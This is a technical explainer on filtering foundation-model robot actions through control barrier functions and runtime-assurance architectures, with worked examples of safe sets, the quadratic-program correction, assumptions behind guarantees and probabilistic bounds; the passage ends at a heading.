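# Filtering the actions of foundation-model robots through certified controllers

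## What it means to plan with a foundation model and filter its actions

A foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on broad data. Robotics groups use these models to choose a robot's next action because one model can handle many instructions and many rooms. But the model's output is hard to predict, and a robot can break things or hurt people. Action filtering puts a much smaller program, the safety filter, between the model and the motors. The filter checks each action the model proposes, passes the acceptable ones, and changes or replaces the others. Because the filter is small and its rules are explicit, an engineer can prove properties of it that nobody can currently prove of the model.

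*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) starts with a robot arm that is told to fetch a dish while a glass stands nearby. The gripper has a clear route to the dish, but the forearm behind it will sweep through the spot where the glass stands. The instruction mentions only the dish, so an arm that knocks over the glass has still done what it was told. In Agarwal's simulations, π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, completed the task in 62.93% of episodes and disturbed the hazard in 65.62%. It completed the task without a collision in only 29.35% of episodes, so more than half of its successes included a collision.

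### One command, from camera to motor

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA): it turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a typical interface. The model takes a picture from a fixed camera, a picture from a camera on the wrist, the arm's own position readings and the sentence. It returns a short sequence of actions, an action chunk. Each action consists of six numbers for a small shift and rotation of the gripper, plus a command to the gripper itself. In Agarwal's system a chunk holds ten actions and the arm executes one every 50 milliseconds, so a single call of the model covers half a second of movement.

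Before the episode starts, a separate perception system finds the glass and fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter also stores five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. For each action in the chunk, the filter reads the arm's measured position and calculates how the proposed gripper motion would move each of these five. It then searches the motions that keep all five clear of the glass for the one closest to the proposal. If the proposal already keeps them clear, the filter returns it unchanged. In the dish case, the proposal violates the forearm's constraint, so the filter returns a somewhat different gripper motion that carries the forearm past the glass.

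The corrected motion goes to the robot's ordinary low-level controller, which calculates the joint movements and drives the motors. Fifty milliseconds later, the filter checks the next action the same way, using a new measurement of the arm. The filter needs only the proposed motion, the robot's state and a description of what to avoid, so it doesn't use or change the model's weights.

### Plans and motion commands

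A foundation model can also direct a robot at a higher level. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that compose plans from a fixed library of skills. Told to bring a bottle of water from the kitchen, such a model writes a sequence of calls (move to this location, grab that object), and other software carries out each one. PaLM-SayCan and Code as Policies, both from 2022, work this way. Some planners output positions instead of skill calls. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) includes a vision-language model that takes an image and a text and returns a list of waypoints, which software joins with straight lines.

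VLAs drop the intermediate plan. RT-2 outputs motions as tokens, the units a language model uses for text. The 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA also builds on a language model. The π series adds a separate network for continuous motion to a pretrained vision-language model.

The filter can check where a whole plan leads before the robot starts to follow it. But the straight lines between waypoints don't account for momentum or motor limits, so the robot may be physically unable to follow them. A motion command is closer to something the robot can execute, but it covers only a fraction of a second and shows little about where the arm will be afterwards.

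### Why not prove the model safe?

Tools for verifying neural networks take a box of possible inputs from the user and carry upper and lower bounds through the layers to compute a box guaranteed to contain every output. Repeating this calculation over time with a mathematical model of the robot gives a region that contains every state the robot can reach from its starting states, so if the region stays clear of the glass, the robot does too. Engineers call this region an over-approximation of the reachable set because it may also contain states the robot can't reach.

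The bounds get looser as the network grows, and eventually the region is so large that it overlaps every obstacle and can't be used to prove anything. Nath and colleagues put the limit at controllers of a few hundred neurons, while the planners they want to use often contain millions. OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) can't be compared directly with a count of neurons, but the model is clearly far over that limit. A VLA poses a further problem because its input is a photograph. Nobody knows how to write down the box of all photographs of kitchens, whereas a box of starting positions for a robot is easy to write down.

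Statistical methods, which estimate from samples how often the robot stays within bounds, scale better. Nath and colleagues object that their guarantee is weaker. They add that one popular method, conformal prediction, assumes the calibration data and later data are interchangeable, which is often false when a robot reacts to its own past movements.

One could also train the model to avoid collisions. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but they object that it puts no check between a bad output and the motors, so when a hazard unlike those in the training data leads the model to make a mistake, the robot executes it. This seems right, and it holds however good the model's typical behaviour becomes.

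### What "safe" means to a filter

A filter needs a definition of safety that a computer can evaluate many times a second. Checking that the robot is not touching anything is not enough, because a collision may already be unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but to stop in time it would have to brake at roughly 170 times the acceleration of gravity. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the safety requirement now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the car can keep meeting it.

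For the car the calculation is short. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and b the hardest braking available. The stopping distance is v²/2b, so the car is safe as long as 2bd − v² is not negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write safe sets in general this way, with a function h of the state x:

C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

The state x is the list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, needed to predict the motion. The function h is positive inside the safe set C, zero on its edge and negative outside.

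Forward invariance is the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it:

if x(0) is in C, then x(t) is in C for every later time t

Whether a safe set is forward invariant depends on both the robot and its controller. For example, the same car stays inside the safe set if the driver brakes in time but leaves it if the driver keeps accelerating. A safety filter is meant to make the safe set forward invariant whatever actions the model proposes.

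### The parts of a filter

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The monitor checks whether a proposed action preserves safety. The fallback policy is a controller that can by itself keep the robot in the safe set, for instance by braking to a stop. The intervention scheme determines what the robot executes when the monitor rejects that action.

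The guarantee works by induction. The robot starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor accepts a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe from the state that follows. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts instead, and by assumption it can keep the robot safe. Either way, the robot reaches the next step in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, so the same argument applies again.

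Sometimes no available action satisfies all the constraints, so the filter's optimisation problem is infeasible. Some filters have no working fallback for this case, which leaves a gap in their proofs. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's implementation logs the event and executes the model's original action. Anyone judging a safety claim should find out early which of these a system does. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs not only correct optimisation but also recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

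As for the intervention itself, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the options into replacement, projection and masking.

- **Action replacement** discards a rejected action and substitutes a safe one, which may have nothing to do with the original. It can come from the fallback controller or from a random draw among the safe actions. The arm heading for the glass would probably just stop.
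- **Action projection** substitutes the closest safe action. If a is the proposal, the filter looks for the action â that minimises the distance between a and â, subject to the condition that â passes the safety check. Agarwal's filter is of this type. The method needs a sensible measure of distance, which a list of discrete skills may not have.
- **Action masking** restricts the choice beforehand, so that the model can only pick from safe actions. With a skill library this can be as simple as removing an entry from the menu. With a VLA it means intervening in the part of the network that generates the actions, and the builder can no longer treat the model as a black box.

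Krasowski and colleagues compared the approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance despite being comparatively simple. That ranking may not hold for a pretrained VLA, because the agents in the study learned with the filter in place and could adapt to it. A VLA with fixed weights will keep proposing the same motion towards the glass.

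Wang and colleagues note that a filter which switches to its fallback only at the edge of the safe set can produce jerky motion, because the model keeps driving the robot back to the edge and triggering the switch again. Projection generally gives smoother corrections. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid the abrupt switch by executing a weighted average of the model's proposed action and the fallback action, with more weight on the fallback as the risk grows.

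### Where the idea comes from

Engineers had to use components they could not verify long before foundation models existed. The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem (Crenshaw, 2008). *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system was running. Lui Sha, one of its designers, published the general principle in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

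*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper by Sha, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a system has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that has not. It runs the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or alter them. If the result arrives in time and a quick check confirms the order, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the slow program. The output is always correct, even if a person does the fast sorting. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the proven control laws of the 747, can handle.

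The unverified component can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016, after which his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

Simplex supplied the architecture, but the mathematics of staying inside a set came from other work. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed, in effect, that a system stays in the set where a function h is non-negative exactly when h never decreases at the edge of the set. In the 2000s, researchers trying to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching arrived at a similar condition, apparently independently, and called the function a barrier certificate. Finding such a function proves the system safe without simulating all its possible trajectories.

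A barrier certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. Ames and colleagues describe control barrier functions, which go further by limiting how fast h may decrease, and so determine which actions are allowed in each state. For a large class of robot models, this limit is linear in the action. A computer can then find the allowed action closest to the proposed one by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem for which fast standard solvers exist. Agarwal's arm solves one at every control step.

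### What the proof can ignore

In all of this work, the proof covers the filter and a mathematical model of the robot, and it treats the proposed action as an arbitrary input. Nath and colleagues state that they assume nothing about their planner beyond its inputs and outputs. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any primary controller, their term for whatever proposes the actions. A team can therefore replace its VLA with next year's version and keep the proof, provided the robot, the filter and the conditions stay the same. This is a large practical advantage when models change every few months. Hobbs and colleagues add that a team using a filter still needs some confidence in the primary controller. That is hard to dispute for a robot that has to be useful, because if nearly every proposal is bad, the filter will keep the robot safe but the robot will never complete its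 task.

The filter is also less independent of learned components than it sounds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) says existing filters have "zero confidence" in learned components, because their backup policies never use those components' outputs, and argues that this is much too conservative for robots that depend on learned perception. The kitchen arm is such a robot, since a vision-language model decides that the glass is the hazard and a learned detector finds it in the image. If the detector puts the ellipsoid in the wrong place, the filter will guard the wrong place, and the proof will not reveal the error.

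Agarwal acknowledges that the filter preserves its modelled safe set under idealised conditions, such as exact geometry and a stationary hazard, that the deployed system does not meet. Across the simulated tests, the filter cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. Agarwal presents collision reduction in the deployed system as an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

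## Stating the safety requirement and the assumptions behind it

A team that wants to claim more than an observed reduction in collisions should write the claim down before it builds the filter. The wording determines what the filter has to measure and what the proof has to cover. The general form is:

> Starting from any state in a named set, the robot stays in the safe set for a stated time, whatever sequence of actions is proposed and whatever disturbance occurs within a stated bound.

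"Every sequence of proposed actions" is what lets the team ignore the foundation model. "Disturbance" has a broad meaning here. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, use it for wind, worn motors and errors in the motion model itself. Their version of the claim has no time limit:

x(k) is not in F, for every step k ≥ 0 and every sequence of disturbances in D

F is the set of failure states, such as those in which the glass has been hit, and D is the set of disturbances the designer has allowed for.

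### The gripper and the glass

"The gripper does not touch the glass" needs some work before anyone can prove it. Let q be the list of the arm's joint angles. Let h(q) be the shortest distance between the gripper's modelled shape and the glass's modelled shape, minus a margin of one centimetre. The simplest motion model says that the joints turn at the commanded velocity v plus an error d. The claim then reads:

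If h(q(0)) ≥ 0 and |d(t)| ≤ D throughout, then h(q(t)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to 60 seconds, whatever the VLA proposes.

Here D is the largest error the designer allows for. In this model, the arm can change speed instantly, so the safe set needs no allowance for braking distance. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a velocity model of this kind for a filter that guards the whole arm and any object it holds. The filter's guarantee holds for the real arm only if the low-level controller follows the commanded velocity closely enough. If it doesn't, the state must include joint speeds, and the safe set shrinks by the braking distance, as it did for the car.

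The ordinary words in the claim matter too. A claim about only the gripper remains true when the elbow breaks the glass. The usual benchmark also measures whether the hazard moved, rather than whether the robot touched it. Agarwal counts a collision when the hazard's movement, summed over three axes, exceeds one millimetre. The simulator recorded contact between the robot and the hazard in 82.05% of the unfiltered model's collision episodes, but in only 48.29% of the filtered model's. An arm that pushes a bowl into the glass without touching the glass itself would satisfy the claim above and still fail the benchmark.

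### The seven assumptions

A safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. Hsu and colleagues reject the common objection that such guarantees promise absolute safety. For a filtered robot, the guarantee depends on seven assumptions.

1. The motion model and the disturbance bound are right. The filter predicts how each candidate action will change h, so a wrong prediction can let a bad action through. Agarwal's filter, for example, assumes the smallest joint motion that produces the requested gripper motion, while the simulated arm's controller may choose a different one. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) defines a "barrier loss", which measures how much model error hurts the safety condition. A loss larger than the filter's margin is the sign of failure, and an engineer can look for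 it by comparing predicted and measured h after every step.

2. The modelled shapes contain the real robot and the real hazard. Wilkinson and colleagues check a finite number of points on the arm, which by itself proves nothing about the surface between them. They therefore place the points so that every spot on the surface is within a distance ε of one, and enlarge all obstacles by ε. They also add points around any object the gripper holds. Without those extra points, the share of episodes free of collisions fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. A depth reading from the glass that lies outside its modelled shape shows that this assumption has failed, ideally before anything breaks.

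3. The robot starts in the safe set. The sign of failure is a negative h at the first reading. This can also happen in the middle of a task. When the gripper closes on a banana, the banana becomes part of the robot's shape, and it is still touching the table. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is then outside the safe set, where the filter's condition only drives it back towards the set.

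4. A permitted action always exists within the actuator limits. Some definitions of a control barrier function, including the one in *VLPSA*, let the command be arbitrarily large, so a proof can depend on a joint speed the motors can't reach. A fast obstacle can demand exactly that. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) lists the construction of valid barrier functions under input limits among the field's major remaining challenges. The solver reports an infeasible problem when this assumption fails, provided that the engineer has written the limits into the problem. Otherwise it returns an impossible command and the motors saturate.

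5. The condition also holds between updates. The arm keeps executing one command until the next arrives. In Agarwal's tests the hazard moves at 50 millimetres per second and the tracker measures its position every 250 milliseconds, so it travels 12.5 millimetres between measurements. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, bound how far the state can move in one such interval and build that into the condition. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) instead treats the effect of holding a command as a disturbance, which shifts the set that the filter can guarantee. A faster recorder exposes the failure if it finds h below zero between two updates at which h was positive.

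6. No command bypasses the filter. Kim and colleagues make this part of their definition of a guardrail. A recovery routine that writes directly to the motors would violate it, and so does Agarwal's practice of executing the original action when the problem is infeasible. The sign is a command in the motor log that doesn't match any output of the filter.

7. The safe set describes the harm that matters. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot that carries a hot pan past a child. They suggest a clearance of 0.3 metres to prevent a collision but 1.0 metre because of the heat, and a filter with only the collision distance would allow the pan too close. The sign of failure is an injury, a breakage or a hurried press of the stop button in a run where h stayed positive throughout. Rules about meaning, such as how to hand over a knife, belong under this assumption.

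When one of these assumptions fails, the filter usually keeps running and its output looks normal, so each assumption needs its own check. The last assumption is the hardest to monitor, because evidence of its failure tends to appear only after the harm. Averages can also hide its failure. In one of Agarwal's tests, a wrong name from the vision-language model made the filter guard the wrong object in six of 624 episodes, yet the overall collision rate was the same as with corrected names.

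*VLPSA* shows how failed assumptions can lead to collisions in practice. With complete coverage of the environment, its filter should in principle prevent all collisions of the kind the evaluation counts, but they still occurred in 8.8% of simulated episodes. Wilkinson and colleagues give three causes. Some obstacles were not visible to any camera, and some held objects slipped in the gripper. Both of these concern the shapes (assumption 2). The third cause concerns the motion model (assumption 1), because contact with the simulator's simplified collision shapes stopped the arm from following its commanded velocity.

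### Kinds of bound

A worst-case bound for all time is the strongest form of the claim. Nobody can check infinitely many steps, so the proof has to use forward invariance. A worst-case bound over a finite horizon is easier to prove. Nath and colleagues verify that from every state in a starting box, and under every disturbance in a stated range, the robot stays in the safe set for K steps and is in the goal region at step K. The result does not cover step K + 1, so the team must also show that the robot can wait safely in the goal region or start another verified motion from there.

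A probabilistic bound allows failures at a stated rate even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for cars, where rare events cause much of the harm. The same rate allows far more failed runs if it applies to each step rather than to the whole run. At 20 steps per second, a 30-second task has 600 steps. If each step independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, the whole run would be safe only about 55% of the time.

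Many probabilistic bounds come from conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin for the next run. Lindemann, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, favour it because it scales to complex systems and is easy to understand. To bound the motion model's error, a team runs the robot n times and records the largest error in each run. For a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest of these n errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, that is the 95th smallest. The largest error in a new run then stays within the margin with probability at least 95%, taken over the random variation in both the calibration runs and the new run. At the same α, fewer than 19 runs make k larger than n, and the method gives no finite margin. When a claim needs several margins, their failure rates add up under the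 union bound, which *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses, so two 95% margins support only a 90% claim.

The method assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old runs and the new one together would not change their joint probability. Independent runs of the same robot with the same controller satisfy this assumption, but installing a filter changes the controller. The margin determines how the filter acts, the filter's actions determine where the robot goes, and that affects the model's error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this circular dependence can invalidate the guarantee.

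Their counterexample has one state variable x, which must not become negative. The model is ẋ = u (the rate of change of x equals the command u), but the real system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction of the command's effect wrong. The calibration runs use a constant negative u, which increases x in the real system, so every run is safe and the team obtains a finite margin r. At x = 0, the edge of the safe set, a filter with this margin requires u ≥ r, because in the model such a command keeps x from becoming negative even with an error of size r. In the real system, the same command makes x negative. The model's error at that point is 2u, at least twice the calibrated margin.

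Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues respond by recalibrating after each change of the controller and limiting how much the error can grow from one version to the next. Other methods reweight the old data, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the comparison this requires between the old and new distributions is hard to evaluate in high dimensions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests the finished system, including the filter, from starting states drawn as they will occur in use, and derives a probability of safety from the number of failed runs. This seems the cleanest solution, but unlike the worst-case claim, its result depends on what the VLA proposes, so a team that replaces its VLA has to repeat the runs.

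An observed rate requires none of the seven assumptions. Agarwal's physical arm, for example, touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. But such a rate describes only the trials that were run, and it depends on the counting rule. On the same static benchmark, the unfiltered π0.5 model collided in 83.44% of Agarwal's episodes and 76.9% of those run by Wilkinson and colleagues. The two protocols differ in what counts as a collision, among other things.

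### Why checking samples is not a proof

A barrier function is valid only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the function's condition. Testing a million states without finding a violation does not prove this, because infinitely many states between them remain untested. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a barrier learned by a neural network from sample points may violate the condition elsewhere, even if the training error falls to zero. Nath and colleagues therefore treat learned barriers as a heuristic.

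To close the gaps, an engineer needs to know how quickly the condition can change. If it holds with a margin m at a tested state and its value changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it holds everywhere within a distance m/L of that state. Once such neighbourhoods cover the whole safe set, the test proves that the condition holds throughout the set. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) points out two drawbacks. L describes the worst case, so the method may reject valid certificates, and the number of points grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Testing ten values for each of seven joint angles takes 10 million points, and adding seven joint speeds raises the total to 100 trillion. Even *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) arrives at a sample count that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

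Another way is to test whole boxes of states. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* does this with linear bounds that hold across each box. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) tests only the extreme corners of each box, which is enough because its certificates are monotone, meaning they change in a consistent direction as the variables grow. In each case, the proof depends on a fact about the states between the samples, no matter how many samples are tested.

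### Matching the requirement to a method

Keep-out zones and speed limits suit control barrier functions because they can be checked from the robot's state at a single moment. For a speed limit, h can be the square of the maximum speed minus the square of the current speed. Each limit has its own function, and a single action has to satisfy them all, so each added limit makes it harder to ensure that a permitted action exists (assumption 4).

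Reaching a goal while avoiding a region is a stronger requirement than avoidance alone, which a robot can satisfy by never moving. Reachable sets over a finite horizon suit the stronger requirement. Nath and colleagues check that every intermediate set lies inside the safe set and that the last lies inside the goal. Wilkinson and colleagues add a condition that pulls the arm along the VLA's path, but the filter may relax this condition whenever it conflicts with safety. Their proof therefore covers obstacle avoidance but not reaching the goal.

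Some rules concern order or deadlines, for example "put the knife down before reaching for the cup". The arm's current position doesn't show whether the robot has obeyed them. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, gives each trajectory a score that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule with some margin and negative if it violates the rule. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) predicts the next stretch of the trajectory, puts a conformal band around the prediction and calculates the worst score within the band. If that score is negative, it triggers a safety override. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the method widens the band to allow for a limited difference between the calibration data and operating conditions. Hobbs and colleagues also cite work that builds control barrier functions for signal temporal logic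 tasks.

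## Correcting single actions with a control barrier function

A control barrier function converts a limit on the robot's position, such as a keep-out zone, into a limit on its next command, which is all a filter can change. The closer the robot is to the zone, the more slowly it may approach.

### The condition on each command

The method needs a motion model of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the command, f(x) is the motion without any command, and g(x) describes the effect of the command. Engineers call such a model control-affine because the command enters linearly, so doubling u doubles its effect. If the command directly sets a fingertip's velocity, f is zero and g leaves the command unchanged.

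The chain rule gives the rate at which h changes:

ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h increases fastest. The filter permits a command only if

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a constant, also written α and measured per second. Far from the zone h is large and may fall quickly, while at the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. For Ames and colleagues, h counts as a control barrier function if every state in the region considered has at least one available command that meets this condition. Some earlier definitions required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. Under that rule, an arm could never move closer to the glass than it already was.

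### Why the robot stays in the safe set

With a constant α, the proof takes three lines. The derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is never negative if the condition holds. So e^(αt)h never falls below its starting value, and therefore

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) e^(−αt)

If the robot starts with h ≥ 0, then h stays non-negative at every later time, a property called forward invariance. The inequality also helps if noise pushes the robot slightly outside the safe set, where h is negative. The lower bound on h then rises back towards zero, provided that the robot can still satisfy the inequality outside the set.

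The proof requires h to have a continuous gradient, and f, g and the filtered command to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes them by at most a proportional amount. Otherwise the equation of motion may not have a unique solution. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the filter's output is Lipschitz continuous. A VLA's commands jump, which breaks this assumption at each jump, but the value of h stays continuous, so an engineer can apply the proof to each interval between jumps and join the results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) handles a policy with random actions similarly, by treating the robot as a system that switches between controllers with a minimum time between switches.

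Ames and colleagues also require h to have a non-zero gradient on the edge of the safe set, because their proof uses Nagumo's theorem, whose condition applies only at the edge. With h = −x³, for example, the safe set is x ≤ 0, but the gradient is zero at x = 0. A robot that crosses this point at full speed has ḣ = 0 there, so it meets the condition even though it is leaving the set.

### Finding the closest permitted command

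At each step, the filter solves this quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² over u, subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here u_model is the foundation model's proposed action. Once the filter has measured the state, u is the only unknown, and the constraint is linear in u. The permitted commands are therefore all those on one side of a flat boundary. If the proposal is on the permitted side, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest point on the boundary.

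This gives a formula for a single constraint when the size of the command has no limit. Let a = ∇h·g(x), written as a vector with one entry per command, and let r be the proposal's shortfall:

r = −αh − ∇h·f(x) − a·u_model

- If r ≤ 0, the filter returns u_model.
- If r > 0, the filter returns u_model + r a/‖a‖².

Suppose a point fingertip is 0.15 m from the centre of a keep-out sphere with a radius of 0.10 m. Taking h as the distance to the surface gives h = 0.05 m. With α = 2 per second, h may fall at no more than 0.10 m/s. The model outputs a velocity of 0.30 m/s towards the sphere and 0.10 m/s sideways, so the shortfall is 0.20 m/s. The vector a has length 1 and points away from the centre, so adding 0.20 m/s along it leaves 0.10 m/s towards the sphere and 0.10 m/s sideways. The filter doesn't change the sideways motion because that motion has no effect on the distance at this instant.

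If the model keeps proposing to approach too fast, the permitted speed falls as the fingertip nears the sphere. The remaining distance is 18 mm after half a second and 7 mm after a full second. The fingertip keeps getting closer but never reaches the sphere.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same quadratic program to the actions π0.5 outputs. Its filter, AEGIS, encloses the gripper and one obstacle in ellipsoids fitted to camera data and calculates h from the gap between them. The program has one linear constraint and uses α = 10 per second. Each correction took 0.356 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, about 1/47 of the VLA's inference time.

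### Choosing α

In the fingertip model, the robot can stop instantly, so approaching at 0.30 m/s from 5 cm away is not yet dangerous. The filter slows it because of the chosen α. A real arm needs time to slow down, and α determines how early and how hard it has to brake:

| α (per second) | Permitted approach speed at 5 cm | Distance at which a 0.30 m/s approach starts to slow | Deceleration at that moment |
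|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 m/s | 60 cm | 0.15 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.10 m/s | 15 cm | 0.6 m/s² |
| 10 | 0.50 m/s | 3 cm | 3 m/s² |

The last column follows from the condition. While the filter holds the robot to its limit, the robot approaches the hazard at speed αh and decelerates at α times that speed. A small α keeps the arm slow over much of the workspace, which can make a task near the hazard impractical. With a large α, the filter intervenes later, but the robot needs stronger motors and tolerates less delay between updates.

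The effect of α depends on the formula for h. For the same sphere, h could also be the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius, which is easier to differentiate. The safe set is identical, but with α = 2, the permitted approach speed at 5 cm falls from 0.10 m/s to 0.083 m/s. A team that changes its formula for h should therefore tune α again, even if the hazard has not changed.

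### Allowing for disturbances

Suppose the fingertip's real velocity can differ from the commanded velocity by up to 0.04 m/s in any direction, because the low-level controller doesn't track it perfectly. In the worst case, all of this error points towards the sphere. The filter therefore has to keep 0.04 m/s in reserve, and the permitted approach speed at 5 cm falls from 0.10 to 0.06 m/s. For a general h and an error in ẋ of at most D, the robust condition is

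∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h‖D ≥ −αh

Within 2 cm of the sphere, the permitted approach speed is negative, so the filter commands the robot to move away even if the model's proposed action is to stand still. At the surface, the filter has to command 0.04 m/s away from the sphere to ensure that the robot does not move inwards.

Without the extra term, the same disturbance could push the fingertip at most D/α = 2 cm into the sphere. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* proves more generally that a somewhat larger set remains forward invariant under disturbances. Instead of adding the term, an engineer could enlarge the sphere's radius by 2 cm and keep the original condition. The resulting condition is the same, and the enlarged sphere is easier to draw and check. In both cases the guarantee depends on the 0.04 m/s bound, which the team should check with the filter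 running.

### Several constraints at once

Suppose a second hazard, with its own constraint, is 2 cm away on the side towards which the fingertip is moving. With α = 2 and no disturbance, the permitted sideways speed is 0.04 m/s, so the filter returns 0.10 m/s forwards and 0.04 m/s sideways. The two corrections don't interfere because the hazards are in perpendicular directions. In other arrangements, correcting for one hazard can move the command towards another. Applying the one-constraint formula to each hazard in turn may then give a command that violates an earlier constraint or isn't the closest safe command to the original, so filters use a solver instead.

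When velocity is commanded directly, hazards are stationary and there is no disturbance, the program always has a solution inside the safe set, because standing still satisfies every constraint. With a disturbance, the program can be infeasible. For example, if the fingertip is in a narrow gap with a hazard 1 cm away on either side, the robust condition requires it to retreat from each at 0.02 m/s, which is impossible.

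Actuator limits can also conflict with the constraints. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact region in which a solution exists when the motion model and safety limits are linear. An arm among curved obstacles does not meet those conditions.

### What "closest" measures

When a command mixes translation and rotation, the quadratic program needs a way to compare metres per second with radians per second. Otherwise, the choice of units affects which safe command counts as closest to the original. Suppose a corner of the gripper is 0.2 m from the point about which the gripper rotates, and the filter has to reduce the corner's approach speed by 0.20 m/s. It can move the whole gripper away, turn the gripper so that the corner swings away, or do both. If the program measures translation in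 metres and weights all numbers equally, the correction is 0.192 m/s of translation and 0.038 rad/s of rotation. If an engineer changes only the units, from metres to centimetres, the correction becomes 0.05 cm/s of translation and almost 1 rad/s (57 degrees per second) of rotation.

A weighting matrix makes this choice explicit. The program then minimises

(u − u_model)ᵀ H (u − u_model)

where H is positive definite, meaning that every change to the proposal has a positive cost. Ames and colleagues allow H to vary with the state. In the example, giving rotation a weight of 0.04 m², the square of the 0.2 m lever arm, divides the correction evenly. Translation at 0.10 m/s and rotation at 0.5 rad/s then each contribute half. If the gripper holds a full cup, the rotation weight should be much higher.

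AEGIS uses the unweighted norm, and its motion model scales translation and rotation commands by the same factor. It therefore penalises a change of one metre per second as much as a change of one radian per second. This favours translation for parts of the gripper much less than a metre from the centre of rotation. The preference is a consequence of the units, though it suits many pick-and-place tasks.

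If the filter corrects joint speeds and weights them equally, joints with longer lever arms supply more of the correction. For example, if the base joint is 0.6 m from the relevant point and a wrist joint is 0.1 m from it, the base joint supplies 97% of the correction. The whole arm then swings, even if turning the wrist would have disturbed the task less. A filter that corrects the gripper's velocity leaves this division to the low-level controller, which may use different weights.

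The proof of forward invariance applies to every positive definite H, as long as the regularity conditions hold. A team can therefore tune the weights in H for the task without redoing the safety argument. The weights can also simplify the calculation. Mousavi and colleagues show that a suitable H lets the filter for their linear systems find the exact solution by clipping, without a general solver.

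### Closest at this instant

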